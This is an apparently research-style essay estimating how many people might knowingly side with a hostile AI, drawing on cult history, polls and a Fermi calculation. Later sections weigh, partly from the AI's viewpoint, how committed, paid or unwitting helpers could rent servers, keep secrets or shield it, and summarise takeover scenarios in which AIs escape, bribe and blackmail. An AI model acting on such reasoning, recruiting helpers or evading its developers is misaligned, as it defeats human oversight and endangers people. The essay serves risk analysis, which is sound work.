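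Too few people joined Aum, and Asahara began having members beaten to make them train harder. In 1988 one died during the training, and the leaders hid the death. When another member threatened to reveal it, Asahara had him killed. He justified the murder by expanding the meaning of *poa*, a ritual to help a dead person's spirit to a better rebirth, to include killing people to stop them from committing sins that would send them to hell. Members later killed a lawyer who was investigating the movement, along with his wife and baby son. After Aum's candidates lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, Asahara taught that most of humanity was beyond saving and that a final war was necessary. The belief that killing was holy therefore developed partly as an excuse for crimes Aum was already committing.

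Some of Aum's scientists secretly made chemical and biological weapons. The Tokyo subway attack on March 20, 1995, killed at least 13 people and injured thousands. Asahara may have meant it to start the final war, but he more likely wanted to disrupt a police raid he knew was coming. Aum killed 27 people in all, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

Aum's senior members included doctors, lawyers and graduates of elite universities. In Radicalisation Research's *In the aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, argues that they joined for reasons that made sense to them, often because successful careers had left them dissatisfied, and that they sincerely believed in what they did. He rejects the explanation, which many Japanese people accepted, that a manipulative guru had controlled their minds. One of the doctors said he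 felt elated when Aum's leader, Asahara, chose him to help kill a lawyer. Education does not guarantee that people will avoid this kind of commitment, and this is relevant to movements whose believers are engineers.

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan at its peak, and around 1,100 of them had left their families to live in its communes. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Trials and Sentencing against Aum Shinrikyo Cult Members* (2005), reports that prosecutors indicted 189 people for all of Aum's alleged crimes. Ten people took part in the subway attack itself, according to the encyclopedia article *Tokyo subway sarin attack*.

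| | Share of about 1,100 commune members | Share of about 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ten participants in the subway attack | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 189 people indicted for any Aum crime | 17% | 1.9% |

The 17% is a maximum, because some of those indicted may not have lived in a commune. Many of the 189 played minor roles. By August 2005, 174 of them had received final judgments, and half of these were suspended sentences. But the count of ten participants leaves out Asahara, who ordered the attack, and some of the people who made the gas. Total membership is also uncertain. Another encyclopedia article, *Aum Shinrikyo*, puts it at just over 4,000, which would raise the 1.9% to nearly 5%.

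Most Aum members knew nothing of the plot. Even many senior members seem not to have known how large the weapons program was, because Aum kept its departments separate. Ordinary members heard violent teachings, and some chanted songs in praise of nerve gas, without necessarily knowing that the group was making it. CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* cites the Japanese security agency's estimate that some 10,000 lay followers supported the commune residents financially. These followers were committed to the religion, but most did not know they were helping with the attack. Between 80% and 90% of members left after the police raids and the first confessions. Some may have left out of horror, and others because the movement was collapsing.

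Neither 1.9% nor any other figure from Aum is a reliable estimate of the share of believers who turn to crime. Aum is famous because its members committed mass murder, so choosing it as the example guarantees a high rate. Suppose there were 400 apocalyptic groups, including Aum, with 10,000 members each, and that Aum's 189 defendants were the only offenders in any of them. The rate across all the groups would be about one in 21,000, compared with 1.9% within Aum.

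### Why most apocalyptic groups stay peaceful

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), written in December 1999, cites an estimate of 1,200 active cults worldwide, about 400 of which expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. In at least one group, a Ugandan movement, about 780 members died by murder or suicide in 2000, according to the encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements*. The same article reports more than 2,000 religious groups in the United States in the early 2000s, and fewer than two dozen involved in killings or suicides with multiple deaths since the 1970s. That is about 1%, including groups whose members killed only themselves.

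Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists have expected the end of the world for generations without becoming violent. Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group that had moved to Texas, alarmed the press in 1998, when rumors spread that its members would kill themselves if God failed to appear. Nobody was hurt when God did not appear. In 2003 the Japanese police and media called the reclusive group Panawave the "next Aum", but it turned out to be harmless.

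Researchers who have compared the violent groups tend to mention four conditions:

- **Isolation.** Members live apart and hear about the outside world mainly from their leader, so nobody is around to tell them that a plan is mad.
- **A leader without limits.** Followers believe they can be saved only through one person, who is above ordinary law and morality. Charisma alone is not the problem, since Martin Luther King had plenty of it.
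- **A sense of persecution.** Members believe that enemies are trying to destroy the group, whether or not this is true.
- **A part in bringing on the end.** Members think they must fight in the final conflict, or start it, instead of waiting for God.

Persecution is the condition that outsiders can most easily make worse. The Branch Davidians, a community near Waco, Texas, expected the apocalypse to begin with an attack on them. In February 1993, armed federal agents who suspected weapons violations raided their home, which seemed to confirm the prophecy. After a 51-day siege, the FBI attacked with tear gas, and 74 residents died in the fire that followed. According to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, official pressure can make a group more extreme, which leads to more pressure. But outside pressure does not explain how Aum's violence began, because its leaders were beating members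 and hiding a death before that pressure became serious.

The fourth condition also needs qualifying. *New Religious Movements* suggests that groups that give humans a large role in preparing for the new age tend to be patient and less confrontational because they expect the work to take a long time. The dangerous belief is that the present world is beyond saving and will be destroyed very soon.

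These conditions explain past disasters better than they predict new ones. Researchers derived them mostly from about five famous cases. Wessinger (2000), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, lists 13 worrying characteristics but warns that finding them in a group does not mean it will turn violent. Chen Tao had several, including a belief that devils possessed 90% of people in East Asia. Wessinger finds it reassuring when a group isn't under attack, answers questions openly, takes part in its local community and seeks converts without preaching hatred. Cimino (2002), in *Violence and new religions*, reports that the sociologist David Bromley also thinks violence is hard to predict from objective measures, because so much depends on whether a group feels under attack.

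### Do AI movements meet these conditions?

The organized forms of AI worship meet almost none of these conditions. Way of the Future had no communal life that could cut members off from the outside world, and Levandowski hoped for a peaceful transfer of control. Theta Noir says it has no hierarchy.

Individual chatbot users are more worrying. Someone who believes a chatbot is divine may talk to it alone for hours a day and trust it over everyone else. They may come to believe that its developer is persecuting it, by censoring it or planning to delete it, and that only they can save it. All four conditions can then be present, even though the person has no fellow believers around them. This makes them more like the lone attackers whom McCauley and Moskalenko divide into two types. One type is isolated, aggrieved and often mentally ill. The other is socially normal but feels unusually strong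 sympathy for victims of injustice. Their example of the second type is Clayton Waagner, who decided to act against abortion while holding his stillborn granddaughter, and later shut down clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. A person convinced that an AI system was suffering might feel a similar compulsion, though McCauley and Moskalenko think this type is probably rare.

Successionists are neither isolated nor under anyone's command. They argue in public with critics and with each other, and they don't depend on Sutton or Faggella for salvation. They do give humans a role in ending the human era, since humans have to build the successor, but most seem to imagine years of ordinary research. Believing that the outcome is inevitable could discourage action or encourage it. It gives a patient person a reason to wait, but the Canadian Security Intelligence Service warns that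 a group certain of winning the final battle may try to start it. De Garis's Cosmists, a hypothetical group, would fit that description.

Effective accelerationists distrust central authority on principle, and they can leave the movement by deleting "e/acc" from their profiles. The movement comes closest to meeting the four conditions in its attitude to opponents. People who believe, as Andreessen wrote, that slowing AI is a form of murder could conclude that extreme measures are justified. So far the movement's leaders have mostly written manifestos, founded companies and argued against regulation.

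All these believers can also pursue their cause through a legal, very well-paid career, which Aum's members could not. A software engineer who wants machines to inherit the Earth can apply for a job at an AI company and spend every working day on that goal, whereas Aum's most devoted members had to give up their careers and families. AI believers can therefore do a great deal without going above the second level of the action pyramid, legal activism. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) recommends promoting nonviolent activism to reduce political violence, and the AI industry may have a similar effect by accident.

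A long ban on advanced AI would block this legal outlet and might feel like persecution. Aum became more dangerous after its defeat at the polls. This is a reason for the authorities to enforce a ban carefully, but not a good argument against one, since very few supporters of any cause respond to defeat with violence. The legal route also doesn't help someone who is loyal to one particular AI system, because a job elsewhere in the industry won't stop the system's developer from retraining it or shutting it down.

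### Crimes on behalf of an AI

No one knows how many crimes people have committed for the sake of an AI system. Such crimes can be hard to classify, as one widely reported case shows. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. The chatbot encouraged him, but he was not acting on its behalf. He wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919.

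In 2025 The New York Times reported on a Florida man with a history of serious mental illness who had fallen in love with what he believed was a conscious being inside ChatGPT. He became convinced that OpenAI had killed it and spoke of taking bloody revenge on the company's executives. He never reached them. After he punched his father during an argument about AI, his father called the police, who shot him dead when he charged at them with a knife. He wanted to avenge an AI, but he is not known to have been carrying out any AI system's plan.

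Both cases became news because they involved weapons. Quiet help, such as renting a server as Marta did, would be much harder to notice. A scarcity of violent cases would therefore be weak evidence of how many people would help an AI system quietly.

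## How many people might knowingly side with an AI?

Nobody knows how many people would knowingly help an AI system against other humans, and pollsters don't seem to have asked. The published figures cover related questions, such as whether people would accept human extinction or let AI run the government. Multiplying plausible guesses gives anything from almost nobody to about 27,000 people in the United States. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what share of believers would act.

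### Critch's estimates

The most direct estimate is by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who also cofounded a healthcare company. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch expects 1% to 10% of humans to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people. Mining, freight, construction and other industries that machines need would grow, while healthcare, farming and education declined. People who went along with this would gain power for a while, until they too died and AI systems replaced them. Critch also thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction to serve other goals.

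Critch uses "successionism" to mean expecting AI to cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that outcome. Critch lists six attitudes that can lead people to this view. The last column of the table is an inference and does not come from Critch.

| Attitude | What the person accepts | Would they help a hostile AI out of conviction? |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism or tribalism | Harm to humanity, if it serves their own goals or their group's | No, only for what they would gain |
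| Shortsightedness | Any later consequences, because they are fixated on a short-term goal | No |
| Misanthropy | Extinction, as a punishment for what humans have done | Yes |
| Sacrificial transhumanism | The loss of humanity as the price of a transhumanist future | Only if the AI seemed likely to bring that future about |
| Sacrificial romanticism | Their own death, or everyone's, for an AI they love | Yes, if it was the AI they loved |
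| Sacrificial "AI parentism" | AI succeeding humans as children succeed their parents | Perhaps, if they saw this AI as a worthy child |

Critch compares the first two attitudes to those of tobacco companies and of oil executives who ignore global warming. People like that might become paid helpers, but they have no loyalty to AI, so Critch's 1% to 10% is too broad a group to count as potential committed helpers. The AI systems in this scenario also don't have to be hostile, since they may be obeying successionist owners. Someone could contribute just by investing in an automated mine.

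The figure for developers comes from Critch's conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He says many of them thought that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. If he talked to 300 people, 1% would be three and 10% would be 30, so "many" suggests more than 1%. But his colleagues are not a random sample of AI developers, and people can say such a thing to a colleague without ever having to act on it. Jaron Lanier also relied on private conversations and gave no numbers. Attendance at the New York symposium on succession doesn't measure support for the idea, because some of the people there opposed it.

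The figure for humanity is supported by even less evidence, because it is a forecast of how people will behave as AI takes over more of the economy. Surveys of AI researchers don't provide that evidence. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of researchers on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similar, and the median answer in 2023 was 5%. That answer doesn't measure support for an AI, since a researcher who gives it may be working hard to prevent such an outcome.

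### Would young voters put AI in charge?

A poll published in late 2025 produced much larger numbers. Rasmussen Reports, a polling company, and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41% would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control over most public policy. In the same poll, 36% supported letting the system determine people's rights, including freedom of speech and religion, and 35% supported giving it command of the world's largest militaries.

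The wording encouraged people to say yes. The full questions, in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), each begin with a problem and then offer AI as the solution. The question about lawmakers includes the sentence "Many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of federal and state government officials." The one about armies begins, "Military conflicts continue to rage around the world", and states that the AI system's purpose would be to reduce deaths from war. Neither mentions a drawback or another remedy, such as better politicians. Even so, between 49% and 56% opposed each proposal. The Washington Times (2025) quoted skeptics who warned against concluding that most young people trust AI.

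None of these questions measures support for AI against humans. They describe AI systems that are supposed to serve the public and that people would presumably adopt openly. A voter who wants AI to command armies so that fewer people die has a strong reason to oppose an AI system that kills people. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute saw an "AI strong man mentality" in the results, but he also attributed them to young people's despair about institutions they consider broken and corrupt. That explanation suggests they were rejecting politicians more than choosing AI.

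The poll is more relevant to the danger that voters might give AI systems this much authority by law. A misaligned system might then not need committed helpers.

### Surveys with other wording

People are much less willing to let someone else decide for them when a survey offers alternatives. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that collects public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, and 8.4% chose a human who does so. About half wanted to decide for themselves after an AI helped them understand the issues. Of all respondents, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. But when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never set the rules everyone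 lives under.

Age doesn't explain the contrast with Rasmussen's results, because two-thirds of these respondents were under 35. The wording may not fully explain it either, because they lived in many countries and volunteered through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies.

Americans of all ages give similar answers about decisions that affect individuals. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. According to TechSpot (2026), a larger minority, 15%, would be willing to work for an AI boss, but a company's owners could switch that boss off, which limits its power.

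The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) includes the survey question that comes closest to measuring whether people would side with an AI against human authority. In one of the project's 2025 surveys, 28% thought an AI system should go against existing rules, or the people in charge, when it calculates that the results would be better. This is worrying because a misaligned system could always claim to have calculated a better outcome. But people may have been imagining an AI that ignores a foolish regulation to save a patient's life.

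Other surveys cover what people think they owe AI systems. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Respondents had to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. On that assumption, 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers supported rights to such things as maintenance, energy and self-development. The freight company's agent sought much the same things when it looked for a server. But a person can favor a legal right to energy without wanting an AI system to take it secretly, and strong majorities of both groups thought such a system should treat others well and be accountable for its actions.

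Who is surveyed can also change the results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two groups of American adults who were asked the same questions in late 2024. In the more nationally representative group, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% of those recruited through Prolific, even though the Prolific group had more experience with AI. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and most of the gap remained after adjusting for age, income and similar factors. This is a reason to be cautious about the Collective Intelligence Project's figures too.

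#### Accepting extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 40 of them (22%) chose "not bad." But when asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent extinction, the 183 participants averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. If all 40 had answered 1, the average could not have been higher than 5.7, so at least some of them saw a need to prevent extinction.

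Schubert and colleagues also asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most put no catastrophe first and everyone's death last, but 17% of 257 British participants, 12% of 164 Americans and 34% of 99 Oxford students gave a different order. Some may have thought it would be better to die with everyone else than to live through the aftermath, without wanting humanity to go extinct. Among 97 other students, who read that humanity would otherwise have a long and wonderful future, only 15% gave a different order. Many of these answers therefore seem to reflect how people imagine the future rather than a settled wish for humanity to end.

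Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a more recent survey of 2,000 American adults, asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. It found that 66% called it a good reason and 23% a bad one. The 23% might include people who would welcome extinction, but also people who think it too unlikely to worry about. Some probably misread the scale, on which "good" meant a good reason *not* to build something. Between 22% and 24% of respondents gave a "bad" rating to each of the six risks in the question, including loss of control and concentration of power. If many of them had strong views about extinction in particular, its figure should have differed more from the others.

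The same survey gives a reason to be careful with answers from people in the industry. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. Yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in this group, so some must have supported both.

### Why polls exaggerate rare views

Suppose that 2% of people truly want an AI system to defeat humanity. Among the other 98%, suppose that 4% say yes anyway because they are joking, bored or confused. The poll will show

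2% + (98% × 4%) = 5.9%

or about 6%, which is three times the true figure. Two out of three people who said yes didn't mean it. Careless answers from the real supporters hardly make up for this, because there are so few of them. If 4% of the supporters said no by mistake, the result would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Deliberate concealment could matter more, since anyone seriously planning to help an AI system against humans has a reason not to tell a pollster.

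A pollster who knew the rate of careless answers could subtract it. But if that rate could be anywhere from 2% to 6%, a poll result of 6% is compatible with true support of zero to about 4%. Interviewing more people wouldn't narrow this range, because a larger sample only reduces the error from chance in who is chosen.

In a 2013 poll, 4% of Americans agreed that lizard people secretly control the Earth, an example Matt Williams (2026) cites in *Conspiracy theories*. Scott Alexander named this kind of polling error the "Lizardman constant" and wrote that on very unpopular beliefs "polls can only give a weak signal." The name is a little misleading because the amount of error varies between surveys, as *Lizardmen are Not Constant* argues.

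The share of false "yes" answers can be much higher than 4% among young people in opt-in online polls, which anyone can sign up for. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked people in such a poll whether they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of respondents who described themselves as Hispanic. The true share rounds to zero. An earlier Pew study found that about 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in online polls were bogus, and that they tended to choose positive answers instead of answering at random. This makes "Would you support...?" a particularly risky way to ask about a rare view.

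Rasmussen's poll was partly online, and its results have a similar pattern. Support for letting AI determine people's rights was highest among Hispanic voters, at 50%, and the youngest voters were more likely than those in their late thirties to support giving AI control of the armies. These may be real differences of opinion, or bogus answers may have exaggerated them. But bogus answers can't account for the whole result, because even if 12% of the respondents had said yes to everything, about a third of the others would still have supported giving AI control of most policy. Careless clicking could account for a large part of the 3.7% who wanted an AI to decide for them, because that number is so small.

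Pollsters can measure some of this error. Stafford's *The Lizardman constant* describes a 2026 study in which Robert Ross and colleagues asked more than 1,000 Australians about several conspiracy theories, including one the researchers had made up. People who say they believe an invented theory can't be reporting a view they already held. A survey on AI could similarly ask about an imaginary AI movement. Removing suspicious respondents is difficult. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to do it, and one, checking people against voter records, made the estimates worse because it removed genuine respondents.

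### A rough estimate

With no direct measurement, the best available method is to break the number into parts:

committed helpers = population × share who believe × share of believers who would act × share of those with useful access

Here "believe" means thinking it right for an AI system to prevail over other humans. "Useful access" means a job, skill or permission that most people lack, such as an administrator's password at a data center. The table gives a low and a high case for American adults and for technical staff at the leading AI companies.

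| | Public, low | Public, high | Developers, low | Developers, high | Evidence or assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 270 million | 270 million | 20,000 | 20,000 | Evidence for the public (the approximate number of US adults); assumption for developers |
| Share who believe | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% | Assumption, borrowing Critch's guesses about a broader attitude |
| Share of believers who would act | 1 in 640,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 640,000 | 1 in 100 | Evidence about other causes; assumption that it applies to AI |
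| Share of those with useful access | 1% | 10% | 10% | 50% | Assumption |
| **Committed helpers with access** | **0.04** | **27,000** | **0.00003** | **10** | |

In the low case for the public, there are 2.7 million believers, of whom about four would act. One in 100 of those would have useful access, which gives an expected 0.04 helpers, or roughly a 4% chance that even one exists. In the high case, there are 27 million believers, of whom 270,000 would act, and 27,000 of those would have useful access.

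The share who would act accounts for most of the gap. Raising it alone from the low value to the high one multiplies either result by 6,400, while raising the share who believe multiplies it by only 10. Raising useful access multiplies the result by 10 for the public and by five for developers. Even a perfect poll of people's beliefs about AI would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

The low estimate for the share of people who would act is the crime rate among QAnon believers, and the high one is McCauley and Moskalenko's estimate for people who already thought violence could be justified. Critch's 10% includes people who would merely tolerate being replaced, so applying the one-in-100 rate to all of them almost certainly gives too high a number. The higher rate would be reasonable for ardent believers alone, but there are far fewer of them.

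The formula also leaves out any link between belief and access. People who want AI to inherit the future have a reason to seek jobs at AI companies, so believers might be more common among employees with access than among other developers. But people with access also have well-paid careers to lose, which might deter them from siding with an AI. Even the high case gives only ten developers, though a few insiders could be more useful to an AI system than thousands of outsiders.

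Both rates of action are based mainly on terrorism and rioting, so they may be far too low for a favor as small as Marta's. Suppose that one believer in 1,000, an invented rate, would agree to rent a server for an AI system, and that nearly all of those who agreed could do it. Even the low figure for belief, 1% of American adults, would then give about 2,700 helpers. The number of people who might side with an AI system therefore depends heavily on what it asks them to do. The world has roughly 20 times as many adults as the United States, but most of the evidence is American, and nobody knows whether the same shares would apply elsewhere.

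### What could change the numbers

So far, Americans have grown less fond of AI as it has become more useful to them. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, according to Rutgers, while the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025.

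More impressive benefits might reverse the trend. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, more than for any other benefit. Parents whose child recovered because of an AI system's discovery might feel grateful to it. Few people would be grateful enough to help it hurt someone else. But a small devoted minority could grow even while the average person became more hostile, and these polls would probably miss it.

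Distrust of institutions gives an AI system a better chance of winning support. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But in the 2026 survey, people who thought AI could make better decisions than politicians outnumbered those who wanted it to decide for them by about ten to one. Distrust of a government apparently doesn't make most people want AI to replace it. Attitudes to AI can also change quickly for political reasons. Rutgers found that Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% in less than two years, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. An AI system that seemed to take one side in a political conflict might gain supporters on that side who had no particular interest in AI.

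Sympathy could produce stronger loyalty than either benefits or distrust, especially if people thought a company was mistreating an AI system or planning to delete it. Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% of the more representative group believed sentient AI already existed, and another 38% were unsure. However, people who take AI feelings seriously would not necessarily side with an AI, and may still want it restricted. About two-thirds of the same group wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed.

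Visible harm would probably drive away most supporters, as it did in Aum Shinrikyo after the police raids. People who had joined for the benefits would have less reason to stay, and Faggella's more careful followers could conclude that the system was unworthy. Misanthropes might be pleased. Supporters who blamed the system's developers for provoking it might remain loyal, particularly if they already disliked the victims.

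Support for an AI system depends heavily on whether people know it is hostile. The surveys on AI rule describe a system that is accurate, beneficial or under lawful authority. If pollsters instead described one that had escaped its developers and was killing people, support might well fall to the level that careless answers alone would produce. A hostile system would therefore have good reason to hide its aims, but people who didn't know they were helping it against anyone would be unwitting helpers rather than committed ones.

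An AI system could also tell people part of the truth. Someone might know that the system was defying its developers, and help it for that reason, while believing that it would never hurt anyone. That person would already be a committed helper, because the developers are humans too, but might be horrified if the system went on to harm people. Such people are probably much more common than those who would knowingly help to destroy humanity. An AI system would therefore attract more willing helpers by asking for protection from one unpopular company than by declaring war on humanity.

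## What could committed helpers do for an AI that others could not?

For most tasks, an AI system would do better to hire strangers than to look for believers, because strangers are plentiful and cheap and don't need to know what the task is for. Committed helpers would be more useful when the work requires someone to understand the goal, act without instructions, and continue after the money runs out or the truth becomes known. Nobody has documented an AI system relying on such people, so the comparison below is inferred from how people behave in other jobs and causes.

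| | Committed | Paid | Coerced | Unwitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | High; may act before anyone asks | Limited to what the fee covers | Does the minimum | None toward the real goal |
| Secrecy | Mixed; wants to protect the AI but may also want to talk about it | Fair, until someone offers more for the story | Poor; has a reason to seek help | Can't reveal the plan, but has no reason to hide the task |
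| Reliability | High while the belief lasts | Lasts as long as the payments | Lasts as long as the threat | Good for simple tasks |
| Cost to the AI | Little money, perhaps much attention | A fee that covers the risk | Finding a threat and keeping it credible | Ordinary wages, plus the work of deceiving |
| Supply | Probably very small | Larger | Only people the AI has some hold over | Enormous |
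| Once the truth is known | May stay | May ask for more, or sell what they know | Likely to defect if someone offers protection | Most would stop, and some would report it |

In the last row, an unwitting helper would be learning of the AI system's involvement for the first time. The other helpers know about it from the start, but they might learn that the system is doing far more harm than they expected, or that the authorities have found it.

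### Work that is hard to check

Suppose the hosting company suspends the server that Marta, the dispatcher, rented for the freight company's agent. A contractor who had set it up for a fee would probably forward the notice to the client and wait. Marta knows what the server is for, so she can decide for herself what to do, and she might pay the bill from her savings. Chin and colleagues argue that nobody can stay in control of a system unless the goals of its parts fit the goals of the whole. Marta already shares the agent's goal, whereas an AI system with hired helpers would have to create that fit one task at a time, through instructions, checks and payments.

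The jobs that AI agents now advertise are easy to check. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an offer of $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign." Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* describes a similar task, in which people had to send in photographs of themselves with a sign and only the best three would be paid. But a photograph can't show that someone has kept a secret for a year or reported honestly on what their colleagues suspect. For work like that, an employer has to rely on the worker's loyalty.

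An AI also doesn't have to deceive a believer. Krook compares an AI agent that hires people for a crime to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. This works when the plan can be split into errands that look innocent, but not when one person has to see the whole plan to make a decision. Each additional person is also another who might guess the plan.

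Suppose a plan needs 100 unwitting helpers, and each has a 1% chance of working out what is going on and reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If five believers could do the same work, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, even if each had a 5% chance of giving the plan away. The figures are invented, and few plans would let five people replace 100. A believer who changed sides would also have much more to report than an unwitting helper who only bought a backpack.

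Believers also recruit others. A paid helper might find others for a commission, but each new person would need paying too. Sun Myung Moon's early American followers brought in their friends and gave up their wages for the cause. An AI system with a few followers like that could gain more without contacting anyone new itself.

### How belief gets in the way

Many believers advertise their beliefs. Supporters of effective accelerationism put "e/acc" in their profiles, and Crustafarianism produced a missionary appeal early on. This openness helps a movement win converts, but it is bad for a plan that depends on secrecy. A company worried about its staff could learn a good deal from what they post, although it would miss quiet believers, and most of the people who post openly would be harmless.

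Followers who act without instructions can also hurt the AI system. They may do something reckless, such as threatening an executive, and lead investigators to a system that had been hiding successfully. A contractor who did only the work they were paid for would pose less of this risk.

Believers quarrel among themselves, as some of Joseph Smith's followers did over who should lead them after his death. One follower of an AI system might be loyal to a particular model and want to stop its developer from retraining it, while another might welcome a better successor. If two copies of the system gave different answers, each could end up with its own faction. A system that could talk to every follower might settle some of these disputes, though it might also be the subject of them.

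Finally, a believer who helped an AI system because they thought it was wise and gentle has a reason to leave if they find that it is neither. A paid helper who never admired the system can't be disappointed in this way. Commitment is therefore most dependable when the follower's beliefs about the system are accurate, or when the follower can't find out that they're wrong.

### Lawful and criminal help

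Much of what believers could do for an AI system is legal. They could vote for candidates who oppose restrictions on AI, lobby, donate money, campaign for AI systems to have legal rights, or argue publicly against shutting down a particular system. They could also commit crimes for it, such as giving it access that its developer has forbidden, stealing a copy of it, sabotaging efforts to contain it, or using violence.

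The best-known gift to an AI system, which was lawful, went to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey programmed to post its thoughts on Twitter, where it became popular with e/acc accounts. In the summer of 2024, Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, which he later described as a grant with no conditions, according to Telegrafi's *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* reports that the chatbot had said it would spend the money on computing and upgrades and "pay some humans to help me out." BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) describes the chatbot as now "fighting to become a person" but warns that many details of the story are difficult to confirm.

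Andreessen's gift shows that an AI persona can attract money from someone who expects nothing back, though he was not helping an AI system against anybody and the gift may have been mostly a joke between people who enjoy internet memes. A misaligned system that was equally entertaining might attract similar gifts and could then use the money to hire people who had never heard of it.

Legal rights could help an AI system more than any gift. If courts let AI systems own property and open bank accounts, a system would no longer need Marta to put her name on a contract. But someone who campaigns for such rights while opposing a takeover is not a committed helper, nor is someone who argues against shutting a system down only because a hospital depends on it. Treating lawful campaigners as suspects would be unfair and might create the sense of persecution that has made some religious groups more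 dangerous.

Lawful help is slow and public, so opponents have time to respond. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within a week would gain little from a campaign for new legislation.

### Human allies in accounts of AI takeover

Nearly all published accounts of AI takeover include human helpers, but few of those helpers are believers. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky considers two situations. In the first, companies run hundreds of millions of AI systems, which wait until they can act together. Human allies help them set up a headquarters that is safe from shutdown, and threats might win over a few political leaders or chief executives. In the second, people have been careful and run only a few advanced systems. One of them breaks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits "a few human allies", and earns money to rent more computers. To outsiders, this could look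 like a group of people running a trading business.

Allies would help more in the second situation, because the AI system starts with so little. But Karnofsky's footnotes give reasons to doubt that it would need them at all. An AI system could rent servers by impersonating a customer, he writes, since nobody has to turn up in person, and it could sign contracts digitally and send the money itself.

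SuperSummary outlines a longer story from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI system called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer and runs it on computers it has acquired by theft, fraud or blackmail. It earns wages by posing as a remote freelancer, bribes researchers, influences lobbyists, supplies tools to criminals, and uses a human intermediary to keep robots in a remote barn. It also befriends isolated people, who come closest to being potential believers. The only religious element is a minor detail in which some neighbors play the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult, which helps spread a pandemic that Sable has engineered. They presumably don't know what they are contributing to.

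Sable later gets unwitting help from far more people than it ever recruited. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that the disease causes cancers that humanity will turn to the AI to cure. In the story, people devote the world's AI chips to running Sable because they need treatment, not knowing that it made them ill. As people die, robots take over their jobs.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the details of its story about an AI called Sable as illustrations, and the story is deliberately slow. The book's supplement *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Sable could plausibly have improved itself straight to superintelligence, skipping most of the plot and leaving hardly any roles for human allies. A review in Lawfare objects that the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

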